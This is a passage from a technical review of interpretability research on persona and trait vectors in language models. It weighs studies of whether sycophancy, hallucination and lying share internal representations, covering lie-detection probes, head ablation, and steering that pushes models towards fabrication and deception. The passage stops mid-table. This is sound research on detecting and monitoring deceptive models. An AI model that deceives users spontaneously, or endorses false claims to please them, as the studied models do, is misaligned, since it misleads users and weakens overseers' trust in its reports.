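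In some settings, the traits that are "like the Assistant" are nearly the same as the "good" ones. Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist who had not seen their results which of 17 behaviours are desirable in a clinician. The psychologist chose seven. By default, two open models showed six of the seven and none of the ten undesirable behaviours. They did not show the seventh, an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. But the models also showed all nine traits that Zeng and colleagues had chosen for AI agents, including "opportunistic" as well as "ethical".

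The distinction affects how to interpret an overlap between the evil and sycophancy vectors. Both vectors could have a component pointing away from the Assistant, as theatrical or poetic writing does. Comparing them with harmless dramatic roles, as suggested earlier for evil and hallucination, would help test this.

### How a shared component can mislead

In one speech model, for example, emotion vectors look similar mainly because they share a direction. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) extracted directions for angry, happy, sad and surprised speech from Moshi, an open model that listens and talks at the same time. Each direction was the average activation for 800 recordings of an emotion minus the average for neutral recordings. The angry and happy directions had a cosine of 0.69, which fell to −0.56 after Kuli removed the main direction shared by all four emotions.

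The size of the drop follows from the geometry. If two vectors have cosine c with each other, and cosines p and q with the direction to be removed, their cosine afterwards is

(c − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

The vectors for angry, happy and surprised speech had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with the shared direction. If two vectors have cosines of 0.89 and 0.90 with that direction and 0.69 with each other, removing it changes the cosine between them to (0.69 − 0.80)/0.20, or about −0.56.

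However, this doesn't make anger and happiness opposites. Kuli computed the shared direction from the same vectors, and three of the four emotions lay close to it. Removing it therefore pushes the cosines between those three towards −0.5, as subtracting the mean did in the earlier example with three traits. Neither 0.69 nor −0.56 is the "true" relation between anger and happiness.

Some of the original similarity came from computing both directions from the same speakers. When Kuli used different speakers for the two directions in each comparison, the cosines between emotions fell by roughly a third. Still, the angry direction from one set of voices was almost as close to the surprised direction from the other set (0.60) as to the angry one (0.65). Yet a linear classifier at layer 24 classified angry, happy and surprised speech correctly 68 per cent of the time, where chance is 33 per cent.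 The model's activations do differ between the emotions, but subtracting averages loses much of that difference.

The shared direction was also useful. Before any of it was removed, steering towards anger made the speech sound more happy than angry, with average classifier scores of 0.33 for happiness and 0.18 for anger. Removing half of the shared direction reversed this, to 0.16 for happiness and 0.29 for anger, but removing all of it cut the anger score to 0.02. For surprise, removing the shared direction made the results worse at every setting. These scores come from an automatic classifier, not human listeners.

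In text models, the shared part can be as general as having something to focus on. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied how a model told to love an animal such as the raven leaves traces of that preference in the lists of numbers it writes. Their 16 traits were eight emotions and fondness for each of eight rare animals. Between 77 and 95 per cent of the reproducible shift in the model's internal state was common to all traits. Telling the model to love something, hate it or just think about it produced similar shifts, with cosines of 0.81 to 0.89, so the common part cannot be affection. Kim and Choi describe it as a generic effect of attending to a target.

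The remainder was small but specific to each trait. Even after Kim and Choi repeatedly banned the characters that revealed a trait in the lists, the remainder in Qwen3-4B identified the right trait among eight in all 789 tests. The raw shifts had cosines with one another of 0.56 to 0.96, so researchers who looked only at those shifts might have concluded that the traits were nearly the same.

The percentages probably don't apply to evil and sycophancy vectors. Kim and Choi compared each trait prompt with a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant. The persona-vector method compares two prompts that each describe a way of behaving, so subtracting one from the other should cancel much of any generic effect. The answer format can still leave a common component, as with the "Yes" and "No" vectors in the 2024 study *Who's asking?*.

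### Forcing vectors to be orthogonal

Papers on ordinary personality traits disagree about how separate the vectors are. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes that some methods combine orthogonal or nearly orthogonal vectors, but cites evidence from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* that the directions for the "Big Five" personality traits depend on one another. The cosine similarities between these directions range from −0.55 to 0.68, with the highest between extraversion and openness.

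The neuroticism vector has a negative cosine with each of the other four trait vectors. Reversing it to point towards emotional stability makes all ten cosines positive, with an average of 0.39. All five vectors then point towards the socially desirable end of their trait, so a shared good-versus-bad component would produce this pattern. The sample is small, though, and one of the ten cosines is close to zero. The paper also finds that three components hold 93 to 96 per cent of the variance among the five vectors in four models. Much of this is expected, because five vectors have at most four components once their average is removed, and three components would hold 75 per cent even if all four were equal.

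The standard way to make two unit vectors a and b orthogonal is to subtract from b its part along a:

b′ = b − (a·b)a

With a cosine of 0.68, b′ keeps about 73 per cent of its original length. Rescaling restores the length but not the lost content, and the result depends on which vector goes first. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* suggests that its fully orthogonal vectors steered so weakly partly because removing the shared structure pushes them outside the range of activations the model normally produces. The loss of the anger effect in Moshi fits this account.

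*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) does produce nearly orthogonal vectors for the Big Five traits that still control each trait independently. It trains the vectors one after another, allowing for how each earlier vector shifts the activations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other result, because retraining can find a new direction that works, while subtraction can only delete part of an old one. Steering also doesn't always require strict orthogonality. In *PERSONA*, pushing a model towards "nervous" changed "careless" by only 18 per cent as much, despite the overlap between their vectors.

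*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) also recommends making vectors orthogonal before steering several traits at once, but the method worked less cleanly for sycophancy and warmth. The researchers wrote examples intended to show only one of the two traits, but some still showed both. Even after they made the vectors orthogonal, hardly any examples were warm without being sycophantic. Subtraction cannot make up for these missing examples, so a sycophancy vector from such data will contain some warmth.

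### The same trait under different personas

All these comparisons assume that a trait has one direction in a given model. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tests this by extracting vectors for the same traits while the model adopts different personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, and the changes were consistent across traits and personas. Vectors that differed more in direction also differed in how they steered the model and in how well they detected the trait.

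*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that Big Five vectors detected personality, but how well they steered it depended strongly on context. Explicit descriptions of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode them.

Most researchers extract evil and sycophancy vectors from a model that starts as the default Assistant. Lu and colleagues found that models leave that persona in ordinary use. In simulated conversations, coding and writing help kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional support and philosophical discussion of AI moved them steadily away. The latest user message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in a model's position on the Assistant axis. A vector extracted from the default persona is probably least accurate in conversations that move the model away from it, where a monitor would be most useful. If the evil and sycophancy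 projections rose together in such a conversation, the change of persona could be the cause, without an increase in either trait.

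## Whether lying, error and sycophantic agreement share a representation

When a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and a language model agrees, the reply is false and sycophantic. It is also a lie if the model represents the claim as false. In that case, sycophancy and deception vectors should overlap, because the same internal signal of falsehood would accompany both behaviours. Two 2026 studies looked for this signal and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Ying and colleagues found that probes for falsehood do little better than chance on sycophantic lies. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey found that sycophancy and lying depend on largely the same components of the model.

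### Probes for falsehood

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethical. They wrote true and false replies for the assistant and averaged Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream over the tokens of each reply. Each probe detected its own kind of falsehood with an AUROC above 0.95. The probes also worked well on the other kinds, with the definitional probe scoring 0.99 on empirical facts.

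The same probes scored about 0.55 on the sycophantic lies described earlier, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question to match the user's. The sycophancy probe transferred poorly in the other direction, scoring 0.60 on definitions. The probes also failed on a second dataset, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement therefore broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on those examples scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it had evidently learned something about literal truth, but with the labels reversed.

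A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, and that training on one kind of falsehood fails to find it. However, they tested this probe on new examples of the kinds it had trained on, and a probe can do well on that test even if the representations of those kinds have no common component. Suppose a model represents factual falsehood along a direction a and sycophantic lying along an orthogonal direction b, and that honest and dishonest examples are 4 standard deviations apart along each. If scores are normally distributed, a probe along a has an AUROC of 0.998 on factual falsehoods and 0.5 on sycophantic lies. A probe along a + b has noise from both directions, which shrinks each gap to 2.8 standard deviations, but its AUROC is still 0.98 on both.

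Ying and colleagues' steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B leaves this possibility open. Steering the model along most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes.

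A harder test uses a kind of lie missing from the training data. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.3-70B in *The Geometry of Lies*. They used five datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies generated by open models, and a sixth dataset of instructed truths and lies. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.73 on the others, while probes trained on five averaged 0.85 on the one left out. Varied training data therefore helps probes detect new kinds of lie, though by less than the all-domain probe might suggest.

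### Why the weighted cosine tracks transfer

The plain cosine between two of these probes poorly predicted how well they transferred. It was close to zero for most pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly. Across all pairs, it explained 56 per cent of the variance in transfer AUROC, while the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98 per cent.

The algebra shows why the second figure is so high. Let δ be the average activation for lies in the test data minus the average for honest replies, and let Σ be the covariance of that data. The linear probe that best separates the two classes, known as Fisher's, is b = Σ⁻¹δ. Substituting this into the definition of the weighted cosine gives

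cos_Σ(a, b) = [ aᵀδ / √(aᵀΣa) ] / √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The term in square brackets is the gap, in standard deviations, between the two classes' scores under probe a. The denominator is the same gap for the best possible probe. The weighted cosine is therefore the fraction of the maximum separation that the transferred probe achieves, and AUROC rises with the probe's separation.

The weighted cosine is less useful for prediction than an R² of 0.98 suggests, because calculating it requires labelled examples of the new behaviour, which would be enough to measure transfer directly. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) also derives conditions under which the linear relation between the cosine and transfer breaks down, including when the reference direction is a difference of means. The usual vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination are differences of means, so the relation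 may not hold for them.

### Base models and chat models

Models represent sycophancy more like other kinds of falsehood before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more heavily, so the result depends partly on how they fitted the probes.

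They suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. There is little evidence for this explanation, because transfer was already weak in the base models, and the chat version of Llama-70B changed its answer to please the user on only 8.5 per cent of questions despite the poor transfer.

### The same attention heads

Pandey compared components instead of probes, in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two contrasts used separate sets of trivia questions. In the first, a user gives a right or wrong answer and asks, "Am I correct?" In the second, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls the first sycophancy and the second factual lying, but neither requires the model to flatter or lie, because both label prompts only by whether the claim in them is false. A third contrast, for instructed lying, compares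 prompts that order the model to assert a falsehood with prompts that ask for an honest answer.

For each attention head, Pandey took the average vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, subtracted the average for one side of the contrast from the average for the other, and measured the length of the difference. The heads with the longest differences respond most strongly to the contrast. The study compared the top √N heads for each contrast, where N is the number of heads in the model. Two sets of that size chosen at random would share about one head.

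| Model | Heads compared | Shared by wrong users and false statements | Shared by wrong users and instructed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

Across the twelve models, a median of 67 per cent of the top heads for wrong users were also top heads for false statements (range 40 to 87 per cent). The overlap with instructed lying was usually smaller. Any two tasks that use the same general-purpose heads would overlap somewhat. To check for this, Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with one that involved no judgement of correctness, and the overlap fell from 13 heads to 5.

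A related comparison in Llama-3.1-8B used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into simpler features. Of the top 100 features for cases where the user is wrong, 41 were also in the top 100 for false statements, and 24 were in the top 100 for an unrelated task, judging whether film reviews are positive. Some of the shared features therefore seem to serve evaluation in general.

### What happens when researchers silence the heads

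When Pandey set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, agreement with wrong users rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. The result counts slightly against the idea of a shared falsehood detector, because Pandey chose these heads partly for their strong response to false statements, yet removing them did not reduce accuracy. Other heads may carry the same information, or the model may not use these heads to judge whether statements are true.

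The effect also differs between models. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every user who was wrong, and silencing its shared heads cut agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions stayed at 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

Another intervention, removing the whole "sycophancy" direction from the residual stream, raised agreement with wrong users from 10.5 to 100 per cent in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. This increase makes sense if the direction represents "the user is wrong", since a model without that signal would be less likely to disagree. Removing an ordinary sycophancy vector should instead make a model less sycophantic.

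### Path patching

Two tasks could use the same heads but connect them differently. To check, Pandey used path patching, which measures the effect of a single connection:

1. Run the model on a prompt with a correct claim and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a matching prompt with a false claim.
3. During the second run, replace what one head sends to one later head, or directly to the model's output, with the saved version. Leave every other connection alone.
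4. Measure how far the model's answer moves back towards its answer in the first run.

Repeating this for many connections, or edges, gives a list of effects for each task. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects for wrong users and false statements had a correlation of 0.993 over 275 edges. Over the 216 edges common to all three contrasts, the third being instructed lying, the correlations ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, which comes from a different developer, they ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

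These correlations are high, but a few strong edges can produce most of a correlation. In Phi-4, the shared heads restored 90 to 102 per cent of the original answer and the other heads restored almost none of it. When effects are this uneven, two tasks that agree on the strongest edges will have a correlation near 1 even if their weak edges are unrelated. The evidence also varies more between models when researchers patch whole heads. Of the 15 heads with the largest patching effects, the tasks shared 10 in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. In 70-billion-parameter models, tracing connections between heads required too much computation, so Pandey measured only direct effects on the output.

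### Opinions use the same heads but another direction

Pandey also tested agreement on matters with no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, some of the top heads for this contrast were also top heads for both wrong users and false statements, an overlap the paper puts at 51 to 1,755 times chance. These multiples make the overlap look larger than it is, because the number of heads expected by chance to appear in all three short lists is far below one. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the overlap is four heads, which is 51 times chance.

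The direction that separates the two sides of an opinion was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. Silencing the common heads had small effects, in opposite directions in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B. The result is a reason not to treat sycophancy as one thing. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also finds that probes transfer between factual and opinion sycophancy much better in one model than in another.

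### How far the two studies can be reconciled

The opinion result suggests one way to reconcile the studies. Each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B can write in 128 independent directions, so two behaviours can depend on the same heads without sharing a direction. A probe for one behaviour may then miss the other, because probes detect directions.

But Pandey also reports shared directions. In six models, the cosine between the directions for wrong users and false statements was 0.44 to 0.73. These values should be compared with the cosines Pandey got after shuffling the labels, which had a high 95th percentile of 0.30 to 0.50, depending on the model. The real cosine of 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.06 above this baseline, while the margin in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.24. Probes trained on wrong users also detected false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.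 These scores are well above most of those Ying and colleagues found.

Pandey attributes the gap to the type of probe, arguing that a probe fitted to the full residual stream also learns details of its own task, while a difference of means keeps mainly what the tasks share. But the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the probe that scored 0.83 on Gemma-2-2B. It calls the probe a difference of means within a shared subspace in one place and a logistic regression on the residual stream, the kind of probe Ying and colleagues used, in another. If the second description is right, the type of probe cannot explain the gap.

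There is a better explanation in the data. In the pairs that Ying and colleagues built, the model agrees with the user in both replies. The user's answer matches the one the model gave on its own in the honest reply but not in the sycophantic one. Both studies therefore compare users who are wrong with users who are right, at least as judged by the model's own answers. But Pandey reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, while Ying and colleagues average over the answer.

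Pandey's prompts end just before the model gives a verdict. In both prompts, the correct verdict is "no" or "false" for a false claim and "yes" or "true" for a true one. The shared direction may partly represent this coming verdict. In Gemma, one end of the direction is associated with words such as "none" and "neither", and the other with "yes" and "agreed". The replies that Ying and colleagues compared do not differ in this way, because the model names a multiple-choice option every time. The coming verdict might also explain the opinion result in Gemma-2-2B. That model agreed with more than 90 per cent of the opinion prompts, so its verdict would rarely have differed between them. *Who's asking?* found a comparable effect of "Yes" and "No" answers on trait vectors.

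The studies also differ in which replies they include. The model gave in to the user in every sycophantic example in the truthfulness study, but on most of Pandey's prompts with wrong users, the model would not have given in. Gemma-2-2B gave in 28 per cent of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 3.5 per cent. An average over all these prompts may show that a model registers the errors it corrects without showing that it registers the errors it agrees with.

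One of Pandey's analyses does separate the two cases, using the logit lens, which turns the residual stream at each layer into a provisional next word. The gap between trials where the model resisted and trials where it gave in was widest before the final layer in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but not in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey interprets the peak before the final layer as the model working out the right answer and then overriding it. But the peak only shows that the two kinds of trial already differ at that depth. It doesn't show whether the middle layers favoured the right answer when the model gave in.

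Researchers have not settled whether a model that gives in to a user's false claim represents that claim as false in the same way as any other false statement. Pandey argues that it does. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on sycophantic lies detected new ones with an AUROC above 0.95, but probes for ordinary falsehood barely detected them. Researchers could settle much of this by applying the same truth probe to the end of the prompt and to the reply, using only trials where the model gives in.

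### Whether training separates sycophancy from falsehood

The two studies also seem to disagree about training. Ying and colleagues found that post-training weakens the connection between sycophancy and falsehood, while Pandey found that the connection survives training against sycophancy. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share base weights but had different post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39 per cent in the first to 3.5 per cent in the second, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72.

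Pandey then trained two small chat models to prefer replies that correct mistaken users. Sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, but the AUROC for transfer from wrong users to false statements changed by less than 0.03 in both.

These findings are compatible. Ying and colleagues compared base models with fully trained assistants. Pandey mostly compared assistants with other assistants, and the experiment on small models used only 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The large shift could occur when a model first becomes an assistant, and later adjustments could make little difference.

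### Sycophantic characters and lies

Unlike the previous two studies, Al Zami and colleagues used a persona-type sycophancy vector, built from a model playing sycophantic and non-sycophantic characters. In Llama-3.3-70B, they subtracted the average activation for five anti-sycophantic roles from the average for five sycophantic ones. None of the roles was deceptive, yet this direction detected lies with a mean AUROC of 0.94 when they excluded one dataset, in which the model falsely denies having knowledge. That score was higher than those of all the other detectors they compared, including one built from deceptive and honest characters.

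This is the most direct evidence here that a persona-style sycophancy vector overlaps with deception, though much of the overlap may come from role-play. In a related test that included the omitted dataset, Al Zami and colleagues repeatedly divided 25 random characters into two groups and used the difference between the groups as a lie detector. The best few per cent of these contrasts scored 0.83 or more. The Assistant Axis described earlier would explain this, since a model that lies may also move away from its usual persona. Another contrast, which combined deceptive characters with characters who deny what they know, did well on three models but did worse than chance on Qwen2.5-72B.

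### Hallucination and lying

A hallucinating model and a lying model can write the same false sentence, but only the lying model has the right answer available. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a question about which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, asked once plainly and once by a self-described loyal AMD user. A model that answers Intel both times is truthful, while one that answers AMD both times is hallucinating, because it is consistently wrong. A model whose answers vary without a pattern is guessing. A model that answers Intel to the plain question but AMD to the AMD user is being deceptive, and its answer to the AMD user is also sycophantic.

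Behaviour alone does not always distinguish lying from error. Wu and colleagues count it as a sign of deception when a model gets a hard question wrong but answers a simpler part of it correctly in the same conversation. They acknowledge that a model could also do this because the hard question is too difficult for it, so they also require a consistent bias towards one kind of answer.

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations for correct answers, wrong answers it gave while trying to be correct (hallucinations), and wrong answers it gave after an instruction to lie. In a plot of the first two principal components, hallucinations were generally closer to correct answers than lies were. Correct answers and hallucinations were hard to tell apart in the first layers but diverged in later ones. These results suggest that hallucination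 and deception vectors should be quite different. But only the lies followed an instruction to lie, while correct answers and hallucinations both followed a request to answer correctly, so some of the separation probably comes from the instruction.

Silencing heads gives stronger evidence that lying involves extra processing. Huan and colleagues chose questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when asked plainly and nearly always got wrong when told to lie. They then searched for the heads whose removal most reduced lying. Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads lowered its rate of false answers to the level of ordinary hallucination. Evidently the model still had the correct answers available and, when told to lie, used a small set of heads to suppress them. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing heads had the opposite effect and made the model agree more often with users who were wrong.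 These results don't contradict each other, because the models and the methods of choosing heads differ, but they show that "heads for lying" can refer to heads with opposite effects.

Al Zami and colleagues removed the effect of wording by comparing lies and honest replies that consist of the same sentence. In one Liars' Bench dataset, a model says whether it knows the answers to questions about hazardous topics. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it does know, and honest otherwise. To build a direction for knowledge, the researchers used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. Claude Opus wrote both sets. They then added the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones.

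In Llama-3.3-70B, this knowledge direction separated the lies from the identical honest denials with an AUROC of 0.79. The direction from deceptive and honest characters scored 0.72, which is within the range that random directions reached (up to 0.73). Results on other models were mixed:

| Model | Knowledge direction | Deceptive characters or a related contrast | Upper end for random directions |
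|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The Gemma test had only 34 lies, and in every model the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so differences in topic may explain some of the separation. Still, the results suggest that "this character deceives" and "the answer is available" are separate pieces of information, at least in Llama. The first may be mostly absent when a character lies about its own knowledge.

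In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on ordinary lies and tested them on the same dataset's false denials of knowledge, using Mistral-Small-24B. Most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents false denials of knowledge and invented facts in opposite ways. The wording of the replies is a simpler explanation. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset were denials, while few of the honest replies were. A probe that scores modest or cautious language as honest would therefore tend to score the lies as more honest than the honest replies. This is another case where a low or negative relation between two traits could come from the style of the examples.

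The extraction prompts for the hallucination vector tell the model to invent facts, so the positive examples resemble instructed lies more than mistakes made when attempting a correct answer. If the model represents the correct answer but makes up another, the example fits the definition of deception. If the subject does not exist, as with the Pacific Tree Octopus, there is no true answer to hide, but the model may still represent its answer as invented. An overlap between this vector and a deception vector therefore would not show that ordinary hallucination resembles lying. A better comparison would use errors the model makes on plain questions and correct answers it gives to equally plain prompts.

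### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most deception vectors come from models instructed to deceive, while the main practical worry is a model that deceives without instructions. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Each system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact that the model could reveal or hide. In the instructed version, the prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave it an incentive to deceive. Luikham treated fabrication (stating something false) and omission (leaving out the relevant fact) separately.

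When Luikham computed the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception from the tokens of the reply, their cosine at layer 35 was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, against about 0.01 for random vectors. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were 0.05 and 0.01. Since the choice of token changed the result this much within one model, there is good reason to expect that token position contributes to the disagreement between Ying and colleagues and Pandey.

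Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.92 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. Instructed lies may be easier to detect. Luikham also suggests that spontaneous examples, which a judge model labelled from their content, give a probe less opportunity to rely on features of the instruction. A probe trained to tell instructed fabrication from omission failed on spontaneous deception, where it correctly identified only 16 per cent of the fabrications.

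Steering worked better the other way round. The table gives the judge's average fabrication score, from 0 to 100, for prompts that offered an incentive to deceive or ordered the model to be honest.

| Prompt | No steering | Towards instructed deception | Towards spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Instruction to be honest | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |

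For omission, the two directions were closer in strength, and the spontaneous one had more effect on prompts with an incentive to deceive (87.8 against 75.5). Steering away from deception also transferred. In scenarios where the model fabricated an answer on its own, subtracting the instructed direction made 97 per cent of the replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86 per cent honest. Random directions made 35 per cent honest, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

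The steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where the cosine between instructed and spontaneous deception was close to zero. Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32 and the cosines above are for layer 35, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, the experiment suggests that two deception vectors can be almost at right angles and still push a model towards the same behaviour.

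## How different kinds of sycophancy relate to each other

Like deception, sycophancy covers several behaviours. A model can endorse a user's false claim, flatter the user, adopt the user's opinion, or abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Researchers have extracted vectors for all of these, and some are nearly at right angles to one another. The size, and even the sign, of a correlation between sycophancy and evil or deception can therefore depend on which behaviour the sycophancy vector came from.

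### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) separates three behaviours. *Sycophantic agreement* means repeating a user's false claim when the model knows the right answer, and *genuine agreement* means repeating a true one. *Sycophantic praise* is exaggerated flattery of the user, whether or not the claim is true. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that calls the user brilliant and answers 5 shows both kinds of sycophancy.

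They built nine datasets from sums and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Whether the user's claim was true, whether the model agreed with it and whether the model praised the user all varied independently. The user claimed to be a mathematics professor, so praise for a simple subtraction was clearly excessive. To rule out ignorance, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80 per cent of 50 attempts when the user expressed no view.

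For each behaviour, the researchers took the average activation at the end of replies that show it and subtracted the average for all other replies. They then found the main direction that the nine datasets had in common and compared these directions layer by layer. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The cosine then fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose moderately from layer 30. The cosine between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

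Steering also mainly changed the behaviour it targeted. The table shows the change in the steered behaviour in percentage points, averaged over layers, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
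| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The main exception is praise in Llama, where the side effect was larger than the effect of steering towards sycophantic agreement itself. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so the test could hardly show genuine agreement rising or sycophantic agreement falling as a side effect. The researchers measured praise separately, by having the model complete a sentence about the user, so the figures don't show whether a steered model flatters people more while agreeing with them.

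On harder questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's false claim 49.8 per cent of the time. Strong steering along the sycophantic-agreement vector still mainly affected sycophantic agreement, but the effect was small. It lowered the rate by 4.5 points or raised it by 2.9, and changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2 points.

A cosine near zero does not require two separate mechanisms. Suppose the activations contain a direction **a** for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction **t** for the truth of the reply. If the four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, subtracting the average of all other replies gives vectors proportional to

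genuine agreement: a + t

sycophantic agreement: a − t

and the cosine between them is

(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

In early layers, where the model may not yet have computed whether the reply is true, t would be short and the cosine close to 1. A cosine of 0.07 requires t to be about 93 per cent as long as a. If this account is right, steering should also be selective. Adding a − t should push the model towards agreeing with false claims but have little effect on true claims, where the two parts push in opposite directions and roughly cancel.

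If this account is right, a vector for falsehood has a cosine of about 0.68 with the sycophantic-agreement vector and zero with a vector for agreement in general. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transfer poorly to sycophantic lies, which counts against the account, although their science questions were harder than these sums. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to honesty and deception. Running an ordinary truth probe on their models' replies would test this directly.

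Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, examined a vector that does not distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement. It was the difference between Llama-3-8B's average layer-8 activations before agreeing and before disagreeing. To find topics on which the model was sycophantic, Buchan presented opposite opinions in separate conversations. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably following the user. Steering away from agreement cut agreement on such topics by 89 per cent, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 per cent.

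The two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces at that layer. Their similarity was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. Some of that difference probably reflects subject matter, since one group of topics mostly concerned tastes and the other concerned facts. The steering vector still projected equally onto both, which fits the near-perfect alignment that Vennemeyer and colleagues found in early layers.

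A persona vector for sycophancy usually comes from replies that both agree and flatter. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that such a vector can still steer both behaviours, because an average over mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour. But the mixture makes correlations with other traits harder to interpret. As noted earlier, deceit and warmth can shift the cosine between evil and sycophancy in opposite directions. If an evil vector had a cosine of 0.3 with sycophantic agreement and −0.3 with praise, its cosine with an equal mixture of the two would be 0. With extraction prompts that produced less flattery, the same model would give a positive cosine.

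### Facts and opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. In *factual sycophancy*, the model corrects a false claim but then accepts it when the user objects. In *opinion sycophancy*, the model takes a neutral position but then endorses the user's view as its own. GPT-5-mini wrote the opening of each conversation, including the model's first reply, and the researchers added a blunt objection such as "No, that's false." Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B then wrote the second reply. For each model and subtype, the researchers compared activations from the end of 500 sycophantic replies with those from the end of 500 non-sycophantic replies.

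| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
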